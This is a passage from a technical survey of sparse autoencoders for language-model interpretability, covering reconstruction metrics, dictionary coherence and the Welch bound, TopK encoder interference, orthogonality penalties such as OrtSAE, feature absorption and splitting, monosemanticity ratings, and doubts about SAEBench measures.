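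Zeros are a very weak baseline because the later layers have never received such a state and their output collapses. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses the average state of the batch, which is closer to what those layers normally receive. If this reduced the baseline loss in the example from 12 to 7, the score would drop from 98.2 to 96.4 per cent. This baseline is stricter, but it still compares the reconstruction with a model that has lost nearly everything it had computed about the current token. The compute measure is easier to interpret, but it requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which few researchers outside the large laboratories have. Delisle and Tan simply report the increase in loss.

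In the reported results, the share of variance explained is only loosely related to how much the loss rises when the reconstruction is substituted. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest share of total variance explained among the nine models, but its loss rose by only 0.080, the smallest increase. Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest share, and its loss rose by 0.115, or 0.065 with bypass. The relationship is also loose when only variance outside PC1 is counted. The autoencoders for Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B explained similar shares of that variance, 72 and 74 per cent, but the loss rose by 0.238 for Pythia and 0.089 for Llama.

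Variance explained tracks the increase in loss much more closely within one model and training method. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that the increase in loss followed a clean power law in the squared error when k was fixed and only the dictionary size changed. But TopK autoencoders raised the loss less than other types at the same squared error, so variance explained is a poor way to compare different kinds of autoencoder, though it is a reasonable guide for tuning one kind.

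Neither measure shows whether the directions mean anything. *SAEBench* (2025) treats a good trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, because small gains often don't produce better representations. With whitening, the reconstructions got worse on both measures, but single latents became better at identifying known properties.

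## Are the directions orthogonal?

In most dictionaries, the directions can't all be orthogonal, because there are more of them than the hidden state has dimensions. GPT-2 Small's hidden state has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions in a dictionary of 32,768 can be orthogonal to each other. But the same space can hold a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles.

Random directions give a useful yardstick for how close a dictionary comes to that. Take one direction along the first axis. Its cosine with any other direction is simply the other direction's first coordinate. The squares of the 768 coordinates add up to 1, and in a random direction no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/768. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

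1/√768 ≈ 0.036

which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. In a plane, the same calculation gives 0.71.

The closest pair of directions can have a much larger cosine than a typical pair. For example, 32,768 random directions form more than 500 million pairs, and the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.21. The largest absolute cosine between any two directions is called the dictionary's coherence, written μ. A coherence of zero means every pair is orthogonal.

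### How overlap misleads a TopK encoder

Suppose a hidden state x is the sum of k directions from the dictionary, with positive coefficients. An encoder with tied weights scores each latent by its dot product with the state:

wᵢ·x = zᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)zⱼ over all other active latents j

Here zᵢ is the latent's true coefficient, which is zero if the latent is inactive in the state. The rest is interference, which is zero when the directions are orthogonal. When they overlap, interference can give an inactive latent a higher score than an active one.

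If the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the state is the sum of the first two, (1, 1), then the scores are 1, 1 and 1.41. TopK with k = 2 picks the third direction, which was not in the sum, and drops one of the first two.

Makhzani and Frey proved that this cannot happen when the coherence is low enough. Put the coefficients in order, so that z₁ is the largest and z_k the smallest. If

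kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

then the k largest dot products belong to exactly the k directions that make up the state.

The proof compares the lowest possible score of an active latent with the highest possible score of an inactive one. An active latent starts from a coefficient of at least z_k, and each of the other k − 1 active directions can lower its score by at most μz₁. So

active score ≥ z_k − (k − 1)μz₁

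An inactive latent starts from zero, and each of the k active directions can raise its score by at most μz₁:

inactive score ≤ kμz₁

The condition says that z_k is at least 2kμz₁. Every active score is therefore at least (k + 1)μz₁, which is more than kμz₁. (If μ is zero, the active scores are at least z_k and the inactive ones are zero.)

Successful training doesn't show that the learned dictionary is sufficiently incoherent. Makhzani and Frey argued that it does, because one matrix product then finds the right directions, but the incoherence condition is sufficient for that, not necessary. For example, two directions might have a cosine of 0.9 but never occur in the same state. With k = 1, a state along either direction scores 1 on its own latent and 0.9 on the other, so the encoder is always right, although kμ is well above one half.

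### How many directions the theorem covers

The Welch bound, which dates from 1974, sets a floor under the coherence of any M directions in d dimensions:

μ² ≥ (M/d − 1) / (M − 1)

The dot products between directions form an M × M table. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to M. At most d of them can be nonzero, because the directions lie in d dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is therefore at least M²/d, the value it takes when d eigenvalues each equal M/d. That sum equals the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting the M ones on the diagonal leaves at least M²/d − M, shared among M(M − 1) entries. The average squared cosine between different directions is therefore at least (M/d − 1)/(M − 1), and so is the largest.

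For 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, the floor is √(41.67/32,767), or 0.0357. If all the coefficients are equal, the theorem requires k to be at most 1/(2 × 0.0357), which is about 14. If the smallest coefficient is half the largest, the limit falls to 7. If it is a tenth of the largest, the limit falls to 1. The GPT-2 dictionaries in the previous section used 32 or 64 active latents.

The theorem's limit grows slowly with the number of dimensions. When M is much larger than d, the floor on coherence is close to 1/√d, so the theorem covers at most about √d/2 equal coefficients. Covering 50 would take roughly 10,000 dimensions. The smallest Qwen-Scope dictionaries have 32,768 directions in 2,048 dimensions, which gives a limit of 23, but each token uses 50 or 100 directions. These limits assume the best arrangement that geometry allows. The random dictionary above has a coherence of 0.21,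 so the theorem covers only two directions at a time.

A cleverer encoder would not extend the guarantee. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, restate a classical condition under which a sparse code is unique:

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

If a state had two different codes of k directions each, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. Overlaps this small make that impossible. With μ at 0.0357 the limit is again 14. Beyond it, coherence alone no longer rules out a second code that fits equally well, and even an exhaustive search could not tell which was right. (Makhzani and Frey quote the condition without the factor ½, which is too generous. The two axes and two diagonals of a plane have a coherence of 0.71, so that version would allow k = 2, yet any pair of them can produce any state in the plane.)

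### Beyond the worst case

An encoder can work well even when the guarantee doesn't apply. The proof assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that their effects all add to the error. Usually some effects are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel.

If the 32,768 directions are random and all active coefficients equal 1, the interference on each latent has a typical size of √(k/768), where k is the number of active latents. With 14 active latents this is 0.14, and the encoder nearly always finds all of them. With 64 it is 0.29, but the encoder must distinguish the active latents from more than 32,000 inactive ones, a few of which receive several times the typical interference and can be chosen by mistake. A rough calculation that treats interference as normally distributed gives about 28 correct choices out of 32, but only 39 out of 64. Interference is therefore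 a difficulty at the active counts that researchers use, even when the directions are random rather than the worst possible.

Trained autoencoders can do better than this because training adapts their directions to the combinations that occur. Most recent designs also give each latent an encoder vector separate from its direction. In the example from the section on the k-sparse autoencoder, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) had dot products of 3 and 2.6 with the state (3, 1), but the correct coefficients were 2.25 and 1.25. The encoder vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) give exactly 2.25 and 1.25, because each is orthogonal to the other latent's direction.

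When there are more latents than dimensions, encoder vectors cannot cancel every overlap, but training can make them cancel the ones that cause the most error. In a replication of Bricken and colleagues' work, on an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons, the median cosine between a latent's encoder vector and its direction was only 0.5.

### Overlap in trained dictionaries

The same replication gave an early sign that learned directions overlap more than random ones. Among latents active on more than one token in 10,000, the cosines had a mean of 0.0026 and a variance of 0.002. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions would have a mean of zero and a variance of 0.0005, so the typical overlap was about twice as large as for random directions. MLP activations may be a special case, since they are rarely very negative and their coordinates have a special status.

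The overlap is also well above chance in the residual stream. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) measured the highest cosine between each latent's direction and any other latent's, then averaged these values over the dictionary. With 65,536 latents on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the average was 0.35 for a BatchTopK autoencoder and 0.55 for a ReLU one. The same number of random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would give about 0.09.

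A few pairs of directions are almost identical. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that in some Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of the same model, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. Many of the live ones responded to single digits or letters. They are a tiny part of dictionaries with at least 16 thousand latents, but coherence depends only on the worst pair, and at 0.97 the theorem guarantees nothing for two or more active latents. The nearest-neighbour average is therefore a better summary of a real dictionary than coherence.

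Large negative cosines also count towards coherence, though they may do little harm. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes pairs of latents in which the two encoder vectors have a cosine close to −1, and so do the two directions. Such a pair can represent the two ends of a contrast, as AbsTopK does with one latent. A state that raises one latent's score lowers the other's, so TopK can easily select between them.

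Having enough dimensions for every direction doesn't ensure orthogonality either. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), each latent stands for one category in a taxonomy of reasoning steps, so a dictionary needs only as many directions as there are categories. The researchers hoped to use low cosines between directions as a sign that the categories were distinct, but they dropped the measure because the cosines were close to 1.0 in every configuration. This may be because all the states came from reasoning text and shared a large component, which every latent then had to include.

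Some overlap comes from a poor choice of the number of active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders on synthetic data with known features and averaged the absolute cosine over all pairs of latents. The average was lowest when the number of active latents matched the true number of features present. With too many or too few active latents, each latent mixed parts of several correlated features. Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, which raises the average. Nobody knows the true number for a language model, but the setting with the lowest average cosine might suggest one.

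### A score based on quasi-orthogonality

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, tried to judge autoencoders by how far their codes are consistent with nearly orthogonal directions. Let f be the list of activations for a state x. If the directions are orthogonal and rebuild x exactly, Pythagoras gives ‖x‖² = ‖f‖². With overlapping directions the two can differ, and Lee and colleagues proved that

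|‖x‖² − ‖f‖²| ≤ μ(M − 1)‖f‖²

(They write ε for the coherence μ.) This bound is very loose. For 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, even the lowest possible coherence makes μ(M − 1) about 1,170, so the state's squared length could be anything from zero to more than a thousand times that of the activations. Since only k activations are nonzero, the same argument works with k − 1 in place of M − 1. The bound is then informative for 14 active latents, where the factor is 0.46, but not for 64, where it is 2.2.

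Their score rearranges the inequality, dividing the difference in squared lengths by (M − 1)‖f‖² to give the smallest coherence that could account for the mismatch on a particular token. For a GPT-2 Small dictionary with 12,288 latents, if the activations have twice the squared length of the state, the score is 0.00004, while the Welch bound already requires a coherence of at least 0.035. The score therefore gives almost no information about the angles between directions. It measures whether the activations have the right overall size. Reconstruction error can miss this because overlapping directions with oversized activations can cancel and still rebuild the state.

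Lee and colleagues also report that trained dictionaries often have a higher coherence than √(20 ln M/d), which is about 0.5 for the GPT-2 dictionary above. This bound comes from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that M directions can always fit into a d-dimensional space without exceeding that overlap. Lee and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries can be highly unreliable. Their result shows that the directions could overlap less, but not whether the model's own features do.

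The work also led to a new activation rule, top-AFA, which adds latents until the length of f roughly matches the length of x. An extra loss, (‖f‖ − ‖x‖)², trains the autoencoder to match the two lengths. On layers 6 and 8 of GPT-2, top-AFA had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and BatchTopK. It removes the need to choose k, but the weight of the extra loss still has to be chosen. A weight of 1/32 worked well, and moving away from it gave worse results than ordinary TopK.

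### Training for orthogonality

Korznikov and colleagues wanted to prevent latents that merge separate features. Suppose "red" and "square" have orthogonal directions, and the autoencoder also learns a latent for red squares. It can then represent a red square with one active latent instead of two. The merged latent's direction is halfway between the other two, with a cosine of 0.71 to each, as with the misleading direction in the earlier example. A penalty on high cosines should discourage the autoencoder from learning it.

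OrtSAE adds such a penalty to BatchTopK. The penalty is the squared cosine between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour, averaged over all latents. Comparing all 65,536 directions would take about two billion cosines at every step, so OrtSAE shuffles the latents into eight groups and looks for neighbours only within each group. Any pair lands in the same group on about one step in eight, which is frequent enough. The penalty was noticeably weaker with 64 groups, where the average nearest-neighbour cosine was 0.20, compared with 0.10 for four groups. Applying the penalty only on every fifth step, with five times the weight, worked about as well.

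The table gives results for layer 20 of two models, with an average of 70 active latents. "Composition" is the share of variance in the dictionary's directions that a second, smaller autoencoder explains using four latents for each direction. "Absorption" is the rate at which specific latents activate in place of general ones.

| Model | Autoencoder | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Variance explained | Composition | Absorption |
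|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.549 | 78.4% | 0.527 | 0.371 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.354 | 84.3% | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.148 | 81.1% | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.112 | 83.6% | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-8B | ReLU | 0.517 | 70.4% | 0.413 | 0.490 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.327 | 76.9% | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 0.149 | 72.2% | 0.323 | 0.022 |
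| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 0.107 | 76.2% | 0.316 | 0.070 |

The penalty brings the nearest-neighbour cosine on Gemma close to the 0.09 expected from random directions, and it lowers variance explained by less than one percentage point. So the overlaps between BatchTopK's directions are mostly unnecessary for reconstruction.

The improvement in composition is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly orthogonal directions have little in common, so a small dictionary can't summarise them well, whatever they mean. Absorption is a more independent test, and OrtSAE has clearly less of it than BatchTopK. But Matryoshka autoencoders have the least absorption, even though they have no orthogonality penalty and their directions overlap slightly more than OrtSAE's. Low overlap seems to go with low absorption but not fully determine it.

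Some cases fit the intended explanation. For example, a BatchTopK latent that fired only on "Queen" was almost exactly a weighted sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for the word "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. But the two methods performed similarly on broader measures. GPT-4o-mini was about equally good for both at predicting from a written description when a latent would fire, and classifiers built on a few latents from either method had similar accuracy.

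### Changing one thing at a time

Overlap also affects edits to a hidden state. Adding an amount δ of latent j's direction wⱼ changes the state's dot product with every other direction wᵢ by δ(wᵢ·wⱼ). Miller and colleagues proved that, under a simplified linear model, the resulting output error is at most a baseline error plus a term proportional to the average squared cosine between directions. They therefore expected nearly orthogonal directions to allow edits with fewer side effects.

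They started from an existing TopK autoencoder for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and k set to 20. Their penalty is the sum of squared cosines between pairs of latents, computed over 1,024 random latents at each step. After fine-tuning the autoencoder on mathematics problems, they froze its directions, placed it permanently inside the language model, and fine-tuned the model around it. All the information passing through that layer then went through the autoencoder.

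For the main test, they found 12 latents that each responded to a male first name. They took 30 word problems and swapped every name for every other, giving 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the model used the new name 74.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.2 per cent without one. The rate rose steadily as the penalty increased, and accuracy on the problems did not change significantly. In one case they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one that responded to aquariums. The model wrote about "Aquaman" and still reached the right answer.

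Direct measures of interference were less clear. Miller and colleagues measured what share of the original text reappeared in order after an edit. They also measured how much the set of active latents changed, where lower is better.

| Penalty weight | Text preserved | Change in latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

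Only the strongest penalty did slightly better than no penalty. The weaker penalties made both measures worse. In a second experiment, on Llama 3.2 1B, stronger penalties again made the new name appear more often.

The cause is hard to isolate, partly because the strongest penalty left only about two thirds as many latents in use, and fewer directions are easier to keep apart. A person's name also doesn't affect the arithmetic, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that an edit left the rest of the reasoning alone. Because the model was itself retrained to fit the dictionary, the results are weak evidence of how an ordinary model arranges its features.

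The Welch bound also limits what such a penalty can achieve. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the average squared cosine cannot fall below 0.00042, and random directions already have 0.00043. A typical latent's squared cosines with all the others add up to at least 27. Some spill-over from an edit is therefore unavoidable, and a penalty can at most spread it thinly over many latents, where the TopK rule will usually discard it.

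### When overlap helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that overlap between directions can be useful when features tend to occur together. In the simplest case, two features are always equal and the model has one dimension for both. Suppose each feature has a direction of length 1/√2 along that dimension. If both features have the value 1, the estimate for each is ½ from itself plus ½ from the other, which is exactly right. Under the theory described earlier, the ½ from the other feature would be interference.

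Elhage and colleagues saw correlated features merge into one in some of their toy models, but mostly studied independent features. Prieto and colleagues wanted realistic correlations between features known in advance. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each 20-line chunk of Wikipedia articles, then trained an autoencoder to compress that list into a few hundred dimensions and reconstruct it. Each word is a feature, and training gives it a direction in the compressed space.

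Words that occur together ended up with overlapping directions. The months of the year formed a circle in calendar order, because articles that mention January also tend to mention February or December. No two months were orthogonal, yet a purely linear decoder explained 98 per cent of their variance. "Christmas" lay near "December", so the presence of one helped to rebuild the other. When all twelve months appeared, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, which avoided a false positive.

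"Beatles" is a more striking example, since the autoencoder could hardly recover the word when it appeared alone. In real text it explained more than half of the word's variance, because other words, such as the band members' surnames, supplied most of the evidence. Context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the chunks that contained "Beatles". In chunks with similar words but no "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU removed the false signal.

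How much directions overlap depends on the number of dimensions and on training. Words formed clear clusters by meaning in 200 dimensions. The clusters faded in 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Weight decay favours sharing dimensions because giving all 10,000 words their own directions of length one makes the sum of squared weights about 10,000, while a projection onto 200 shared dimensions makes it only 200. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly orthogonal while Roman numerals still overlapped in order, so different groups of features can need different numbers of dimensions.

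Overlap between related features both helps and hurts a TopK encoder. Suppose ten related latents are active with coefficients of 1, and every pair has a cosine of 0.2. Each scores 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the encoder finds them easily. But an eleventh related latent that is not active scores 2.0, while an unrelated active latent scores only 1, so the encoder would select related latents that are inactive and miss the unrelated one that is active.

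If a language model stores "December" and "Christmas" close together, an orthogonality penalty that forces their latents apart will misplace at least one of them. High cosines in a trained dictionary could reflect such relations, or they could come from latents that mix features, as in *Sparse but Wrong*. The cosines alone don't distinguish the two. Prieto and colleagues' model is far simpler than a transformer, and they don't have a general rule for when a model places related features close together rather than separating them. They suggest using their model to test sparse autoencoders because its features are known. Such tests could show whether a penalty like OrtSAE's removes false overlaps or real ones.

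## Does each direction stand for one thing?

To find out whether a direction has a clear meaning, which its angle to another direction doesn't show, researchers read the text that activates its latent and watch what the model does when they change the activation. Bricken and colleagues did both in their one-layer transformer, most thoroughly for a latent that seemed to respond to Arabic script.

### One latent in detail

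Arabic characters have their own ranges of codes, so a program can easily score how likely each token is to be in Arabic script. Only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the latent, about 620 times their usual share. The Arabic share was 25 per cent at the weakest activations and 98 per cent at activations above 5.

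The latent missed some Arabic text. In a random sample it missed the prefix "al-" five times, and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. Some Arabic characters take two tokens, and the latent usually fired only on the last one. Over 40 million tokens, its activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's score.

When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens, as expected. They also held latents at high values while the model generated text, and the text matched the latents' apparent meanings. These results are good evidence for those meanings, because the autoencoder learned only from the MLP activations and had no information about how they affect the output. No single neuron matched the Arabic latent. The neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with very little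 Arabic.

Bricken and colleagues picked this latent because its meaning is easy to define. The same is true of the other latents they studied in detail, which respond to Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). Most latents need a different test, because no simple program can recognise what they respond to, such as text about fantasy games.

### Ratings by people and by language models

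To find out how clear a typical latent is, one of the paper's authors rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The rater saw examples from 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation and scored each interval separately, because neurons often look monosemantic in their strongest examples but turn out to be polysemantic in weaker ones. A high score required a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the activations and the effect on the output, and scores above 8 meant "quite interpretable". The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not think of an explanation.

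The gap is large, but the test was small, with one rater and 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. It also left out 460 of the 4,096 latents because they were dead or almost never active.

A language model can do the same work on a larger scale. Anthropic's Claude read examples of a latent's activations, wrote an explanation, and then used only the explanation to predict the activations on 540 tokens of other text. The correlation between predicted and real activations was significantly higher for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to predict which tokens a latent makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

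Cunningham and colleagues applied a similar automated method, which OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons, to all six layers of Pythia-70M. Except in the final layers, their latents scored clearly higher than the residual stream's coordinates, principal components and other baselines. Case studies suggested that latents in the final layers still had meanings, but that these were hard to find with the automated method. Principal components follow the directions of greatest variance but were harder to explain than the latents, so a direction's share of the variance is a poor guide to whether it means anything.

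### Explanations that are too broad

The OpenAI method tests an explanation on a mixture of random text and the text that activates the latent most strongly. A sparse latent is inactive on nearly all random text, so the test mainly measures whether the explanation distinguishes strong activations from none. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* warns that very broad explanations can score well. In one example, a neuron or latent responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "the word stop" still scores high.

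Recall is the share of a latent's real activations that an explanation predicts, and precision is the share of the predicted activations that are real. Suppose a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't", and "stop" occurs 200 times in a million tokens, 10 of them after those words. The broad explanation, that the latent fires on every "stop", then has a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 5 per cent. But ten random texts of 64 tokens each would probably not contain "stop", so the test would miss all the false predictions. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

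Measuring precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so the OpenAI team used a much simpler program called Neuron to Graph. It takes a text that activates a latent and finds the shortest ending of that text that still activates the latent at least half as strongly. It then checks which tokens in that ending it can replace. This gives token patterns with gaps, such as a particular word followed by anything. These patterns predicted one latent's activity with 97 per cent precision and 56 per cent recall. For another latent, which was active on assorted strings of numbers, precision was 6 per cent and recall was 5 per cent.

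The team used the same program to compare TopK with ReLU autoencoders that had the same number of latents and a similar number active. TopK had more than 1.5 times the recall and slightly lower precision. Its recall is probably higher because ReLU latents are also weakly active on unrelated text, which no simple pattern covers, while the TopK rule sets those weak activations to zero. So at least part of TopK's advantage comes from removing weak activations, and the directions themselves may not be any more specific to one thing.

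Fewer active latents made the token patterns fit better, but made each latent's effect on the output less specific. To measure the effect, the team removed one latent at a time from GPT-2 Small and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, at that position and later ones. They then computed

(sum of the sizes of the changes)² / (sum of the squared changes)

This measure equals m if a latent changes m scores by the same amount and no others. It averaged 10 to 14 per cent of the number of scores for latents and about 60 per cent for the stream's own coordinates. The effects became more concentrated as k rose, until k reached 512. So no value of k was best for both causes and effects.

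The team also reported that many randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic.

### Splitting and merging

Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. Researchers hope this will give each latent a clear meaning, but several common failures also reduce the error or the number of active latents, so training can encourage them.

In splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. Of the three, one responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. The digit latent gave digits a much lower score as the next token. This makes sense because the tokeniser joins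 neighbouring digits into one token, so a single digit is never followed by another.

Training favours splitting when an autoencoder has spare latents, because splitting can lower the error without using more latents per token. Suppose that states for base64 letters and states for base64 digits lie along two directions with a cosine of 0.8. A single latent halfway between them has a squared cosine of 0.9 with each, so it leaves 10 per cent of the squared length unexplained. Two latents, one along each direction, leave nothing unexplained, and each token still activates only one of them.

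What counts as one thing depends on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary of 512 latents has one latent for base64, while a dictionary of 4,096 has three, each of which may have a clear meaning.

When a dictionary has too few latents, it merges several features into one. The 512-latent dictionary had many latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. This was odd because the model could handle a single token without using its MLP layer. Larger dictionaries replaced the "P" latent with many latents that responded to "P" in different contexts and had different effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the small dictionary had collapsed these into one.

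Features that occur together are especially likely to merge. Take two features, A and B, with directions at right angles. Both have a strength of 1 when present, and B occurs on half of the tokens that have A and nowhere else. Suppose the dictionary has only one latent to spare for them. If the latent points along A, the squared error is 0 when A is alone and 1 when B is there too, or 0.5 on average. The direction

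0.85·A + 0.53·B

reduces the average to 0.19. Training therefore prefers a latent that matches neither feature.

### Absorption and composition

A second latent makes it possible to represent A and B separately, but sparsity discourages this. With one latent along A and one along B, a token with both features needs two active latents, and their activations add up to 2. If the second latent instead pointed halfway between A and B, it could rebuild the token alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a smaller L1 penalty and uses one latent instead of two toward any limit on active latents.

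The latent for A then doesn't activate whenever B is present. This failure is called absorption, and Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to prevent it. The Arabic latent's gap at "al-" looks like an example, since that prefix is always in Arabic script and another Arabic latent activates on it instead. Bricken and colleagues often found such an explanation for the rare gaps in a latent's coverage. These gaps are hard to spot by reading the text that activates a latent, because the missing cases aren't in it. SAEBench tests for them using simple concepts that a program can define, such as words that start with S.

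Composition is similar, except that B also occurs without A, as with the latent for red squares in the previous section. Such a latent is useful when the combination is common and the dictionary has spare latents, so composition should be more likely with a larger dictionary or a tighter limit on active latents.

Real cases are harder to judge. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. A latent for "the" in mathematical text made words like "denominator" and "remainder" more likely, and one for "the" in writing about machine learning favoured "dataset" and "classifier". The model may represent each combination as a separate feature, or it may add a general feature for "the", which favours nouns, to a feature for mathematics, which favours mathematical words. Either would favour mathematical nouns, so the list of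 favoured words doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Separating known concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tested monosemanticity without written explanations. They took texts that already had labels, such as news topics or parts of speech, and measured how well each unit's activations distinguish the labels. For one unit and k labels, the score is

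√((H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k)

where fᵢ is the distribution of the unit's activations on text with label i, M is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of spread. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. The table gives the average over all units for Gemma-2-2B and two of its public autoencoders.

| | Parts of speech | Named entities | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia (14 classes) |
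|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state's coordinates | 0.343 | 0.308 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 |
| 16 thousand latents | 0.539 | 0.581 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 |
| 65 thousand latents | 0.600 | 0.621 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 |

The latents separate the labels better on every dataset. Some of the difference may come from rare latents, because any unit active for only one label scores 1, so a latent that fires once in the whole test would get a perfect score whatever it responds to. The score also doesn't match the usual meaning of monosemantic. A unit weakly active on sports news and strongly active on business news would separate the two topics perfectly, although it responds to both. A latent for football would score badly on parts of speech, since it should fire on both nouns and verbs.

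Fereidouni and colleagues then tried to remove one concept from the model while leaving the others intact. Their method multiplies each activation by one minus the probability that it came from the target concept, so activations typical of that concept nearly vanish. This worked better on latents than on the model's own coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons, but setting the relevant units to zero worked better on latents in only 19. That suggests some latents are shared between concepts, because zeroing latents that each belonged to just one of the labelled concepts should have done little harm to the others. With 16 thousand latents, about 18 per cent of the most active ones were also common to all four parts of speech, compared with about 38 per cent for the model's coordinates.

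### Neurons as a baseline

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether a separate autoencoder is needed at all. Each neuron in an MLP layer already has an activation and a vector that it adds to the layer's output, much like a latent and its direction. They ran SAEBench on these neurons and on autoencoders trained on the MLP output. They also tried keeping only the ten strongest neurons on each token. These are some of the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B:

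| | Autoencoder | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 100% | 16% |
| Score of written explanations | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 |
| Accuracy of classifiers on a few units | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 |

The explanations work almost as well for the ten strongest neurons as for the autoencoder. The neurons show almost no absorption, but this is weaker evidence in their favor than it seems, because a transformer with random weights also scores close to zero.

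One author also judged 50 randomly chosen units of each type from the ten texts that activated them most. Of the autoencoder's latents, 15 had a recognisable pattern, compared with 14 of the neurons, or 18 of the neurons when only the ten strongest counted. Another 50 units came from a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. There, 27 had a pattern, but 16 of those patterns were superficial, such as a particular word. Autoencoders did much worse here than in the ratings from the one-layer model. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but 15 out of 50 is not far from the fifth that Naihin and Stambler's language model rated as interpretable in Qwen3-8B.

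Neurons are a less convincing substitute when only a few are allowed to be active. The ten strongest neurons explain 16 per cent of the variance, far less than the autoencoder, though it probably used more than ten latents per token. The comparison also concerns the MLP output, and the residual stream has no neurons to use instead.

### Doubts about the benchmarks

Many of these comparisons depend on SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six SAEBench measures and found serious problems with two.

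Chanin ran each measure five times on the same Gemma-2-2B autoencoder, changing only the random seed, and used the spread to calculate how far apart two single scores must be to count as a real difference. For written explanations, the threshold was 0.016. The gap between the autoencoder and the ten strongest neurons was 0.010, which is below that threshold, although the noise may differ between autoencoders.

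The two failing measures are spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on deliberately biased examples, such as texts in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents most closely tied to the irrelevant property, here gender, are removed. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and compares the damage to that classifier with the damage to others. When 500 latents were removed, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one.

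Chanin also used artificial states built from 16,384 known directions, so that he could compare the scores with the truth. He trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each, and built one by hand from the correct directions and activations. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of the trained autoencoders beat the perfect one. The autoencoder's clearest win over neurons in Ye and colleagues' results was on this measure, so it is weak evidence. (They had themselves found the scores highly unstable.)

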